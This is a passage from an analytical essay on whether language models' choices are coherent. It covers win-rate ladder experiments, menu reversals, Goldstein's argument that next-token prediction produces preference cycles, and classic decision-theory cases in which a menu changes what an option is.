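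Ajayi and colleagues define a measure of how often a curve crosses one half by more than chance would explain, but their results tables don't include it, so anywhere from none to all of the 40.5% of curves that failed could contain a majority cycle. They remark that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. If so, many of the larger dips probably crossed one half.

Chance could also produce dips. Ajayi and colleagues give win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 as an example of a curve that passes. If these were a model's true win rates and the 20 trials at each step were independent, the measured curve would pass only about 40% of the time. A model that chose the ladder statement 95% of the time at every step would pass less than 2% of the time, because its measured curve would almost always dip somewhere.

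However, the trials weren't really independent. At temperature 0, ten trials in one order are nearly ten copies of a single trial, so the 20 trials carry little more information than two, one in each order. Chance therefore has much less effect than the calculation suggests, although hosted models are not perfectly repeatable and a difference of one trial in 20 is enough to break a curve. Ajayi and colleagues describe two further checks, one that reruns each curve with simulated noise and one that counts only statistically significant dips, but the results tables leave these out too.

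If answers at temperature 0 are fully repeatable, a win rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and 0.5 means that the model chose by position. If choosing by position means that the model is indifferent, a fall from 1 at step 4 to 0.5 at step 5 makes its preferences inconsistent, because step 5 is better than step 4 and step 4 is better than the alligator, yet step 5 is only as good as the alligator. But position bias may be hiding a slight preference for step 5 over the alligator. The bias would then have to be stronger at step 5 than at step 4, since a constant bias would be easier to overcome with the better option. It could be stronger because the statements at the two steps differ in wording and often in length.

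Wording may also matter because Opus 4.6 wrote six of the seven steps in each ladder, while the middle step is the original statement. In the happiness ladder, the original is one short, plain sentence, and the top step adds laughter, tears and an irrepressible smile. In the alligator example, one of the two dips comes at the step up to the original statement and the other at the step up to the longest one. This might be a coincidence, but a model that responds to style as well as to happiness could produce both dips.

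Ajayi and colleagues argue that the dips aren't just noise, because noise would be spread evenly and dips are more common on some subjects than others. With reasoning off, 68% of curves were monotone for ladders about life and species, compared with 38% for personal freedom and 40% for religion. But noise causes more dips where the choice is close than where a model nearly always gives the same answer, so a subject with more close choices would have more dips even if the model's preferences were perfectly ordered. The comparisons also rest on only four ladders for life and species, three for personal freedom and one for religion.

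A stronger point in their favour is that the models responded to the ladders. In 77.2% of curves, the win rate rose significantly from the bottom step to the top. On about 95% of ladders, a step's position also helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. So in most failures, the model was not ignoring the difference between the steps. The evidence suggests that models respond to improvements in the right direction overall, but that some individual improvements make no difference or make an option less likely to win.

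### Size and reasoning

Six of the models took the ladder test twice, with reasoning off and then on.

| Model | Monotone, reasoning off | Monotone, reasoning on | Significant rise, off | Significant rise, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
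| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size. The smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning had more monotone curves than the largest without it. But all three large gains from reasoning were in the GPT-5.4 family. Opus and Nemotron improved by only a few points, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid got worse by almost nine.

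The last two columns show that all six models had fewer significantly rising curves with reasoning on. One likely reason is that reasoning makes choices more decisive. If a model always prefers saving the alligator, however happy the person is, the win rate is 0 at every step and the curve is flat. That preference is coherent, and the curve passes the test because it never dips, but it gives no evidence that the model would rank the steps consistently in a closer contest. Opus 4.6 has the highest share of monotone curves and the lowest share of significant rises, and Ajayi and colleagues note that its average curve is unusually flat. A fairer comparison would use only fixed statements close in value to the steps on the ladder.

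GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than both the smaller Nano and the larger standard model, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes the small model's values more coherent, but they had no distilled and undistilled versions of the same model to compare. GLM-4.5 Base, which had not been through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, scored only 10.1%. This may mean that later training makes choices more consistent, but the researchers scored this model from its token probabilities instead of its written answers, so the comparison is not exact.

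None of this directly contradicts the correlation Wang and colleagues found. They compared models of very different abilities, while the three GPT-5.4 models belong to one family and differ mainly in size. But their study can't separate capability from reasoning, because the six least capable models all answered without reasoning and the six most capable all reasoned at least some of the time. If reasoning reduces position bias or makes choices more decisive, it could account for much of the correlation with capability. The ladder experiment is better designed to isolate reasoning, because it compares each model with itself, but it measures dips instead of cycles.

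### Reversals in larger menus

In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay reports that models were inconsistent much more often when choosing from sets than from pairs. The experiment tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi 3.5 mini) as film recommenders in scenarios based on MovieLens ratings. The models violated transitivity in 5–13% of cases and expansion consistency in 4–6%, but contraction consistency in 37–65% and independence of irrelevant alternatives in 30–59%.

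Much of that divide could come from how violations are counted, because a model that chooses at random will reverse two or three times as often as it cycles. It will produce cycles in 25% of triads. If it picks one of three films and the experimenter then removes one of the other two, it will change its pick 50% of the time. If the experimenter instead starts with five films and removes one it didn't pick, it will change its pick 75% of the time.

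The gap grows when the model does have preferences. Suppose it ranks five films and prefers each one to the next by odds of 3 to 1, whatever else is on the menu. The experimenter samples one answer for each menu.

- **Pairs:** about 6% of triads will form a cycle.
- **Sets:** if the model picks from all five films, and the experimenter removes one of the others at random and asks again, the pick will change about 42% of the time.

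Both figures lie within Upadhyay's ranges, even though this model has a single ranking and follows Luce's rule exactly. Reversals are more common because a menu of five gives the model more chances to pick something other than its top-ranked option, and it is unlikely to repeat any such pick.

This explanation works only if the models sampled their answers. If they used greedy decoding instead, position bias is an obvious candidate for the cause of the reversals, as Yin and colleagues' colour experiment illustrates. The models also sometimes violated expansion consistency, so some of the film menus must have allowed several recommendations, which would change how often contraction consistency fails by chance.

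Larger menus don't always produce so many reversals. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, documentation for a software package, reports a test of GPT-4o-mini, an older model. The model chose among up to five actions in 50 short workplace cases, with 15 menus for each case and five styles of prompt. At temperature 0, 74% to 92% of configurations, depending on the type of task, satisfied the strong axiom of revealed preference. This axiom rules out any chain of choices that leads back to its starting point, so a single contradiction among the 15 menus breaks it. The type of task with the lowest score often had reversals in which a third action changed the choice between two others.

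Buchanan and Foster's test with an inferior third portfolio gives better evidence that adding an option changes a model's preferences. For the seven open-weight models, they worked from the logits, so sampling noise can't explain the result, and they also corrected for position. Those seven models were transitive in at least 95.7% of chains, but for most of them the odds between the original two portfolios shifted considerably when the third was added. In this experiment at least, counting alone doesn't explain the difference between choices from pairs and choices from larger menus.

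The instability changes how strongly a model prefers one option to another, and only sometimes which option it prefers. Gemma 4 had the lowest score on Buchanan and Foster's index, 0.122, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. A change of that size against the preferred portfolio would reverse a 3 to 1 preference, but would leave a 99 to 1 preference at more than 6 to 1. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the instability affects actual choices only when the model is close to indifferent.

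The index also makes models with lopsided probabilities look worse. Buchanan and Foster estimate that one extra percentage point of expected return raises the logarithm of the odds by 1.48 for Gemma 4 but only 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama had the best score on the index, 0.920, which means the third portfolio changed its odds by a factor of less than 1.2. Gemma's odds changed much more, but roughly two extra percentage points of return would have the same effect on them, compared with roughly four for Llama, so the third portfolio influenced Llama more when measured in return instead of odds.

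This experiment also does not test the decoy effect that psychologists have studied in people. A decoy is worse in every respect than one of the original options but not the other, and adding one tends to shift choices toward the option that clearly beats it. Buchanan and Foster's third portfolio was worse than both of the others, so it gave the models no such reason to favour either one.

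## The view that the reversals are incoherence

On the first reading, cycles and reversals show that a model's preferences really conflict. The philosopher Simon Goldstein makes the most ambitious case for this in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*. He argues that cycles follow from the way language models turn probabilities into text, so no amount of additional computing power or data would remove them. Ajayi and colleagues start from their experiments instead, and argue that incoherent values make a model hard to trust.

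### From likely words to cyclic choices

Goldstein's argument uses the fact that language models compute probabilities for the next word and select their output based on those probabilities, either greedily or by sampling. An ordinary agent estimates how well each action would satisfy its desires, given its beliefs, and takes the one with the highest expected value. A next-word predictor outputs the *description* of an action that is most likely to follow the prompt. Goldstein argues that nothing can reliably choose the action with the highest expected value by predicting which description is most likely to come next.

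Goldstein makes two assumptions about the probabilities. One is *semantic coherence*, meaning that the probability of an answer depends on the proposition it expresses. For example, the probability of "yes" to "is A true?" must equal the probability of "no" to "is A not true?". Real models sometimes fail this. A model that learns from the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may be unable to answer who the first woman in space was. Goldstein notes that GPT-4 had this problem much less than GPT-3, and he treats semantic coherence as an ideal that better models would approach. The assumption is generous, because the incoherence then appears even in a model that handles meaning perfectly.

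The other assumption is uncertainty, meaning that the model spreads its probability over several answers. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for each. Semantic coherence then requires a probability of 0.8 for "A or B". A greedy model will deny A, deny B and affirm "A or B". Goldstein concedes that this may not be irrational, since some philosophers think people should assert the likeliest answer.

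The same thing happens when the answers are themselves probabilities. Suppose the model divides its probability among three hypotheses:

- 0.4 on A being 30% likely and B 40% likely
- 0.3 on A being 10% likely and B 20% likely
- 0.3 on A being 20% likely and B 10% likely

A greedy model answers 30% for A and 40% for B when asked about each separately. But "A or B" is 30% likely under both of the last two hypotheses, which together are more probable than the first, so the model answers 30% for "A or B". A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and say 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is the sum of the other two.

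Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found substantial incoherence in models' forecasts of events generated from stock returns. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase this incoherence by an order of magnitude. Such details wouldn't affect a semantically coherent model in this way, so Goldstein's mechanism can't be the whole explanation.

For preferences, Goldstein imagines a prompt that names three actions, offers the model two of them and asks which it would prefer to perform. The model is uncertain which ranking to follow. It gives A > B > C a probability of 0.4, and B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A a probability of 0.2 each. A is above B in the first and third rankings, so the model chooses A over B with probability 0.6. It also chooses B over C and C over A with probability 0.6. A greedy model, which always gives the most probable answer, therefore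 chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle.

Three rankings are enough to produce the effect, as in this example.

| Ranking | Probability | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.35 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.33 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.32 | A | C | C |
| **Greedy choice** | | **A (0.67)** | **B (0.68)** | **C (0.65)** |

None of the rankings is cyclic, but greedy choice produces a cycle because it takes each pair separately and picks the option that the weighted majority of rankings places higher. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle, which voting theorists call Condorcet's paradox. Averaging scores across the rankings would avoid the cycle. If an option scores two points for first place in a ranking and one for second, the weighted totals are 1.02 for A, 1.01 for B and 0.97 for C, and always choosing the option with the higher total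 gives transitive preferences.

Goldstein adds that sampling makes matters worse, because a cycle becomes possible as soon as two rankings have nonzero probability. This is slightly too strong, because if the two rankings are A, B, C and A, C, B, then A wins both of its comparisons and no cycle can occur. But in the three-ranking example, sampling one answer per comparison would produce a cycle 33% of the time, compared with 25% if coin tosses decided each comparison.

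### Which options and which menus

Every choice in Goldstein's paper is between two options. He doesn't discuss larger menus, or whether the A in one prompt is identical or only equivalent to the A in another. Semantic coherence serves as the sameness premise, because it links the answers to different prompts through what "A" means. His prompt always names all three actions, even though it offers only two, which removes one reason to think that the options change from pair to pair. He excludes indifference by stipulating that rankings with ties have a probability of zero.

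The argument also applies to menu reversals. If a model with the three rankings above had to choose from all three actions, A would be its most likely choice, with probability 0.35. If B were removed, the model would choose C over A with probability 0.65. Other mixtures of rankings can produce a reversal without a cycle.

This mechanism is close to the second reading, on which the answers come from several rankings and none of them is incoherent. Goldstein reaches a different conclusion because he reads the model's preferences off its outputs. Someone who took the preferences to be the underlying rankings could accept every step of the derivation and still deny that any preference was cyclic.

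### How much uncertainty it takes

Goldstein says that a semantically coherent model is guaranteed to have cycles once it spreads its probability over enough rankings. Uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee them, because if one ranking has more than half the probability, greedy choice matches that ranking on every pair and no cycle occurs. Even when no ranking has more than half, cycles are uncommon with three options. If every way of dividing the probability among the six possible rankings is equally likely, a cycle occurs one time in 16.

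Buchanan and Foster treat a model's logits as utilities, which suggests a simple counterexample. Suppose the logits for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 whenever those actions are available. At temperature 1, the model chooses A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 88%. These probabilities fit a mixture of all six rankings in which the most likely ranking (A, B, C) has a probability of 0.49. The model is therefore semantically coherent and uncertain, yet its greedy choices always follow the ranking A, B, C.

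The example also gives a reason to doubt Goldstein's diagnosis that probability "cannot be forced into the shape of expected value". He points out that when A and B are incompatible, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, while its expected value is a weighted average of theirs. But a model can choose well without its probabilities equaling expected values, as long as the action with the higher expected value has the higher probability. Goldstein mentions such choosers, which theorists call "Boltzmann rational", in a footnote and leaves them for future work.

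A model with hundreds of options has far more triads in which a cycle could appear, so Goldstein may well be right that nearly every model has some cycles. But he acknowledges that how common they are depends on how uncertain models are between rankings and on whether those rankings largely agree.

His mechanism also limits how strong the preferences in a cycle can be. No ranking can agree with all three choices in a cycle, so the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2. In the three-ranking example they add up to exactly 2. If a model chose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 90% of the time, the total would be 2.7. Uncertainty about rankings couldn't explain that, so the model would have to be semantically incoherent.

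Experiments give mixed support to the idea that models choose from a mixture of rankings. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) compared this idea with the rule that majority choices must form a ranking, and found that the mixture better explained the choices of most of the ten Llama models it tested. But in the moral choices that Wasson and colleagues studied, a general random utility model, which in effect allows any mixture of rankings, did worse than a single ranking, and the single ranking often failed too. Many of the choices in that study therefore violated semantic coherence, at least across the prompts used. This is still incoherence, but a kind that better training might fix.

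### The agent of the model and the agent of the context

Goldstein considers three replies and concedes most to the one that his examples ask each question in a new conversation. If the questions are asked in the same conversation, the prompt for the last one contains the earlier answers. A powerful model that had already said 30% for A and 40% for B could then be certain that the answer for "A or B" was 70%. He accepts that nothing in principle prevents a model from being coherent within a conversation.

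He therefore distinguishes two candidates for the chooser. The *agent of the model* would be the underlying system, with the same beliefs and desires in every conversation. The *agent of the context* would exist only within one conversation, with beliefs and desires that form during it. His argument casts doubt on the first but is compatible with the second. He compares the second to a "resolute" person who has cyclic preferences but, having already chosen A over B and B over C, sticks with A over C. He leaves open whether the early choices give such a person coherent preferences or override incoherent ones.

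Something similar would happen to the model in the three-ranking example. If it chooses first between A and B and then between B and C, its greedy answers commit it to A over C. If it chooses first between B and C and then between C and A, they commit it to B over A. If it stayed consistent with those answers, it would rank A first in one conversation and B first in the other, only because the questions came in a different order.

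Goldstein and Levinstein's later paper, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describes instability across prompts as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, but no longer treats the matter as settled. They suggest that each session may produce a separate agent. On this view, a model that writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday is two agents, and the second wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. Alternatively, a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain behaviour that looks unstable. They also cite coding agents, which break a task into parts, test their work and revise their plans over many steps. But these agents take their goals from the user and start each session with no memory of the last, so Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question remains open.

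Most experiments on cycles ask each question in a separate session. If every session has its own agent, a cycle over three sessions is no more irrational than a disagreement among three people. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) similarly recommends giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing for coherence within that role, because it is unclear that answers given in different roles should agree. But a fixed role doesn't guarantee coherence. Andrews cites a study by Wen in which specialist roles such as "biotechnology expert" made models' choices substantially less consistent with utility maximisation.

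Treating each context as a separate agent also risks making coherence too easy to achieve. In a typical experiment, the role and instructions stay the same and only the pair of options changes. If a new pair is enough to create a new agent, no comparison across separate sessions could count against a model. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, complain that much of the literature assumes an answer to what counts as one language model without a framework for deciding. The agent of the context needs such a framework, one that researchers don't adjust whenever they find a cycle.

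### Coherence inside the model

The next reply is that a model could have coherent beliefs and desires that its outputs do not reveal. Goldstein illustrates this with a person trapped inside a language model who can control only the token probabilities. The person's bets would be incoherent, but there would still be an agent inside. Researchers have looked for beliefs in the probability a model gives to answering "yes" when asked whether something is true. They have also looked in its internal activations, using a separate classifier to try to detect whether the model represents a statement as true.

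Goldstein answers that these internal states don't function as beliefs. A person's beliefs combine with desires to make some actions more attractive than others, whereas a language model selects words by their probability, with no desire involved. He admits that this is not decisive, because a model could develop internal utilities that shape its final probabilities, but he claims that the resulting actions would still be incoherent. However, a model whose internal utilities set its logits, as in the counterexample above, would act on them and, with greedy output, choose transitively. This answer therefore depends on the claim that cycles are guaranteed.

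He argues similarly when he compares language models with people, who also sometimes have intransitive preferences. Human choices can still be explained as attempts to maximise value, with some noise or a few known biases, but he says a language model's choices are better explained by its token probabilities. This doesn't rule out the other explanation, because if the probabilities themselves track utilities, "it follows its token probabilities" and "it maximises utility with some noise" describe the same behaviour at two levels.

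### Dropping the assumptions

A model could also escape the argument by giving up semantic coherence, one of the argument's assumptions. It could treat some questions as primary and adjust its answers to the rest. In the preference example, it would keep its ordinary probabilities for A against B and for B against C. It would then give A a probability of either 1 or just over 0.5 against C, because its other two answers commit it to preferring A to C. Goldstein doubts that training would produce this. Models learn to predict human text, and people who accept A usually accept "A or B" too, so a model that adjusted its probabilities to keep its outputs consistent would predict the text less accurately. He presents this as a trade-off for experiments to measure and does not claim to have proved it unavoidable.

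Alternatively, a model could avoid cycles entirely by being certain of one ranking. Goldstein replies that training discourages certainty. Human text contains many different answers to most questions, so intermediate probabilities predict it best. Developers also penalize extreme predictions to stop the model from fitting its training data too closely.

### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

These last answers assume that training rewards a model for predicting text. Elsewhere, Goldstein sets aside reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the outputs that people prefer, as irrelevant to his argument. He is right about his two basic facts, since a model still computes probabilities and outputs words accordingly after this training. But his case for *uncertainty* depends on what training rewards, and reinforcement learning changes that. If one answer earns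 more reward than any other, a model maximises reward by giving that answer every time. Developers often limit how far the model can move from its earlier predictions, which preserves some uncertainty, but the reward itself does not favour a spread of answers.

Recent models often make forced choices with near certainty. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment with two copies of one portfolio, several models put virtually all their probability on a single letter. This counts against Goldstein's uncertainty assumption, but it does little to show that the models are coherent. Certainty prevents cycles only if the model is certain of the same ranking in every prompt, and these models were certain of a letter rather than a ranking.

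If next-word prediction caused the cycles, they should be at least as common in base models, which have had no other training. But *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* found that only the chat and instruction-tuned versions of its Llama models were intransitive. That isn't conclusive, because a base model that chose nearly at random could satisfy both of the study's conditions. In the ladder experiment, a base model made the least consistent choices of any model.

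Reasoning before answering raises a different problem for Goldstein. A model that reasons still writes one word at a time, but it can use those words to list the considerations, estimate the value of each option and then name the best. In the example with three hypotheses, it could write out the weighted average and answer 21%. After such a calculation, the most likely next word is the option with the highest estimated value, so predicting words and maximising value now lead to the same choice.

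Reasoning can make a model coherent across conversations only if the model arrives at compatible estimates each time. Suppose 60% of its attempts at reasoning favour A and the rest favour B. The final answer may be almost certain once the reasoning is written, but sampled answers will still vary because the reasoning does.

The evidence suggests that much of the incoherence in current models depends on how developers train and use them. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues, who found that models satisfied the axioms of expected utility substantially better when they used more reasoning tokens. But he also cites Paleka and colleagues, who found substantial inconsistencies in forecasts even from models that reasoned at length. On the ladder test, reasoning helped five of six models and made the other worse. Andrews also reports that when Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train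 models on the outcomes of forecasts, the forecasts became more consistent, even though consistency was not the target. An architectural limit would not rule out these improvements, but it gives no reason to expect them.

### The argument from trust

Ajayi and colleagues argue that trusting another agent, human or artificial, requires confidence that its values are both reasonable and coherent. Reasonable values fall within the range that a pluralistic society can accept. If the agent's values are coherent, what it does for one set of reasons is some guide to what it would do for another. An agent could make a reasonable choice in every case so far and still be untrustworthy, because those choices would give no indication of what it would do next. They think coherence is probably necessary for any autonomous system that has to act safely in situations unlike its training, but they don't claim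 that incoherence is inevitable.

Cycles might matter even if nobody exploits them, because they make an assistant's untested choices harder to predict. Suppose a company tests an assistant on pairs of tasks and finds that it puts a customer's privacy ahead of speed, and speed ahead of cost. The company can infer that the assistant will put privacy ahead of cost only if its preferences are transitive. Otherwise, the company has to test that pair too, along with every other pair that might come up.

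However, an incoherent model can still be predictable. One that always chose A over B, B over C and C over A would be perfectly predictable on those three pairs. Ajayi and colleagues' own results show that incoherent models can be fairly predictable too, since many of the win-rate curves had dips. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 80% of the pairings between ladder steps and fixed statements, then used it to predict the rest. They compared trials that the ladder statement won with trials that it lost. On average, the statistical model gave the ladder statement a higher chance of winning in the trial it won for 91.8% of these comparisons, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the steps of the ladder.

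Across the 16 configurations, the more coherent ones were still easier to predict, with a correlation of 0.81. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored 96.1% on the prediction test and GLM-4.5 Base 79.4%. Some of this correlation probably arises because decisive models do better on both the coherence and prediction tests. Trusting a model also requires predicting what it will do in unfamiliar situations, which is much harder than this test, because the held-out pairings came from the same ladders and fixed statements as the rest.

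Coherence isn't sufficient for trust either, as Ajayi and colleagues recognise by also requiring reasonable values. Andrews proposes penalising incoherence during training, but acknowledges that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals. A coherent model with bad values might be more dangerous than an incoherent one, because it would pursue those values consistently.

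The argument from trust also doesn't depend on the reversals being incoherence. If a model ranks options differently because small changes in the menu make them different options to it, its preferences may be coherent, but a user who can't tell which changes matter will be no better at predicting its choices.

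## The view that each menu offers different options

If the options differ from one menu to the next, a model's choices can cycle or reverse even though its preferences are consistent. Economists and philosophers made the same argument about people long before anyone tested a language model, using examples in which a sensible person appears to break the rules of consistent choice.

### The diner, the apple and the cup of tea

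One of the earliest examples comes from a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, and is retold in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009). A restaurant customer choosing between steak and fish orders fish. The waiter then returns to say the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails, and the customer changes his order to steak. He believes that only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails, and he would trust only a good restaurant with a steak.

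Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to him, a bad steak 0 and the fish 6. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that the restaurant is good, ordering steak is worth 5, so he orders fish. If the frog's legs raise that chance to 90%, ordering steak is worth 9, so he switches. He still values good steak, bad steak and fish the same, but the option called "steak" has changed from a 50% chance of a good steak to a 90% chance.

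*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) added two more examples, which *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses in detail. In one, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the fruit basket or take nothing. She would like the apple, but she takes nothing because taking the last one would be rude. She would take that same apple if the basket also held a second one, so her choices are a menu reversal.

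In the other, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and he accepts. If the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, he would have stayed at home. Bossert and Suzumura explain this by dividing "tea" into two outcomes, tea in a house where people use cocaine and tea in a house that is presumably free of it. The guest prefers tea in a cocaine-free house to staying at home, and prefers staying at home to tea in the other kind. When the invitation mentions only tea, he could end up in either kind of house, but he knows which kind it is once the host offers cocaine. This explains his choices only if he also thinks the risk worth taking at first, since a guest who already suspected the host would have stayed at home both times.

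Sen concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something about the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

### Maurice's cycle

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) describes John Broome's example of a preference cycle. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, because a trip to Rome is cultured.

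If there are three options, his preferences form a cycle:

home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

But Maurice cares about what he turned down in order to stay at home. If we count "home, having turned down Rome" and "home, having turned down the mountains" as two options, the same three choices give a line:

home, having turned down Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having turned down the mountains

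We can now assign the four options the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1.

This description also predicts that if Maurice could choose among all three for the first time, he will go to Rome, because staying at home would again mean turning down the mountains. If he stayed at home instead, we would have reason to doubt that cowardice explains his choices.

Filipović notes that the same pattern can arise whenever some considerations matter in certain pairs and not in others. In Wasson and colleagues' example, the model that helped select military targets also had a sensible justification for each of its three verdicts. But a good reason for each choice doesn't remove the cycle. Maurice's boredom and fear apply whatever the alternative is, and they would fit a single ranking. His cycle disappears only because cowardice depends on what he turned down. The same defence would work for the targeting model only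 if at least one strike were a different act depending on the alternative. For example, destroying the religious site might be worse when the model could have hit target A than when it could have hit target B.

### Three ways a menu can change an option

**A menu can carry information.** The diner learns about the kitchen from it, and the guest learns about his host. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that we can describe what these choosers care about, such as the quality of the steak, without mentioning the menu. Other evidence could therefore inform them just as well. If the diner had already read a glowing review, he would have learned little from the frog's legs and would have ordered steak from either menu.

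**A menu can change what choosing an option means.** The guest at dinner already knows everything she needs to know about the apple, but whether taking it is rude depends on what else is in the basket. Similarly, whether Maurice is cowardly to stay at home depends on what else he could have done.

**A menu can change what the chooser gives up.** In a simplified version of another of Luce and Raiffa's examples, an arbitrator divides £100 between two people and cares about how far each falls short of the most they could have received. If either could have received the full £100, an even split leaves both £50 short, and the arbitrator chooses it. If a rule then caps the first person's share at £50, the even split gives her the most she could get but still leaves the second person £50 short. The arbitrator might therefore give her £40 and the second person £60, so that both fall short. This violates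 contraction consistency, because the arbitrator chooses the even split from the larger set of divisions but rejects it from the smaller one.

We need to be careful with this last kind of change, because every choice forgoes something and an ordinary ranking already reflects that. When Maurice compares home with Rome, he already considers what he would lose by missing Rome. A forgone alternative changes an option only if forgoing it matters in some further way, as unfairness matters to the arbitrator.

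Bossert and Suzumura offer a rival explanation of the apple example, which keeps the premise that the apple is the same option in both baskets. They add a list of choices that social norms forbid, including taking the last apple. The guest chooses the best option that the norms allow. She always prefers an apple to nothing, so when she takes nothing, her choice doesn't reveal her preference. On this account, the false premise is that each choice reveals a strict preference.

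Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people don't always obey social norms. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango at a party but leave the last pear. He is weighing rudeness against pleasure, which suggests that rudeness is part of the option rather than a limit on what he can choose. Either account could fit a language model, depending on whether its training taught it to refuse some things outright or to weigh them against other considerations.

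### Menus inside prompts

The diner could look around the restaurant for other signs of quality, but a language model in a new session has only its training and the prompt, which includes the menu. An added option may therefore provide much of what the model knows about the user.

Suppose a user pastes a woman's public posts into a conversation. The assistant can send a summary of the posts or end the conversation, and it sends the summary. In an otherwise identical session, the user also asks for the woman's home address, which adds a third option to the menu, finding and sending the address. This time the assistant ends the conversation. If we call the options "summary", "end" and "address", this is a menu reversal.

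It is easy to find a consistent ranking behind these choices. Suppose that sending the summary to a curious reader is worth 10, sending it to a stalker is worth −50, and ending the conversation is worth 0. The value of sending the summary depends on how likely the assistant thinks it is that the user is a stalker:

- **Without the request for the address:** if the chance is 2%, sending the summary is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 8.8.
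- **With the request:** if the chance rises to 40%, sending the summary is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14.

The assistant should end the conversation once the chance is higher than one in six. Most people would want it to do this, and an assistant that satisfied contraction consistency here would have to ignore an obvious warning or refuse harmless requests.

A model could also face a version of the apple case. An agent that runs computing jobs on a shared machine might leave the last free slot for someone else, but take a slot when two are free. The agent learns nothing new about the first slot from the second, but it can now take the first without shutting other people out.

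How much we can learn about a user from an added option depends on where the option came from. A request for an address is evidence about the user if the user wrote it, but not if an experimenter's program added it at random. Experimenters usually put together the menus in studies of language models, so the extra options are often no evidence about a real user.

However, the model may not know this. If it treats the menu as though a user had written it, it will form a false belief about the user, but that doesn't make its preferences inconsistent. The diner's choices would still be consistent even if the restaurant turned out to be terrible. In Upadhyay's film experiment, for example, a list with several horror films might make a model think that the user likes horror. Removing one of them would weaken that impression and could change which of the remaining films the model recommends. This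 might explain some of the reversals, but to confirm it we would need to know what the models inferred about the user.

Other results are harder to explain in this way. Buchanan and Foster's prompts described investment portfolios by their return and risk, and it is difficult to see what an inferior third portfolio could reveal about the original two. Order effects are also hard to explain, because the position that Yin and colleagues' models favoured depended on how good the options were. A model might treat the order as informative because it assumes that people list their favourite first, but that assumption wouldn't explain why the favoured position changed.

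### When an AI misreads the menu

A model may also choose consistently from a different set of options than the one the user had in mind. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, describe a user who asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation from the economics literature. The user means papers in economics journals, but the AI understands "economics" more broadly and recommends a paper from a political science journal.

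In their theory, the AI has one strict ranking, but it replaces each menu S with an interpreted menu I(S) and picks the best option from I(S). The interpreted menu may leave out options that the user offered or include some that the user did not. Kops and Tsakas impose only one condition on it, *monotonicity*: if every option in S is also in T, then every option in I(S) must also be in I(T). For example, if an AI treats economics as part of social science and considers a paper when the user asks about economics, it must also consider that paper when the user asks about social science.

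This is enough to produce the hotel cycle from the first section. In the following example, the AI always ranks Ash first, Birch second and Cedar third.

| Hotels the user offers | Hotels the AI considers | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | Cedar | Cedar |
| Birch | Birch | Birch |
| Cedar | Cedar | Cedar |
| Ash, Birch | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Ash |
| Birch, Cedar | Birch, Cedar | Birch |
| Cedar, Ash | Cedar | Cedar |
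| Ash, Birch, Cedar | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Ash |

The AI chooses Ash over Birch, Birch over Cedar and Cedar over Ash, and then chooses Ash from all three. The cycle arises because the AI overlooks Ash when the user offers only Cedar and Ash.

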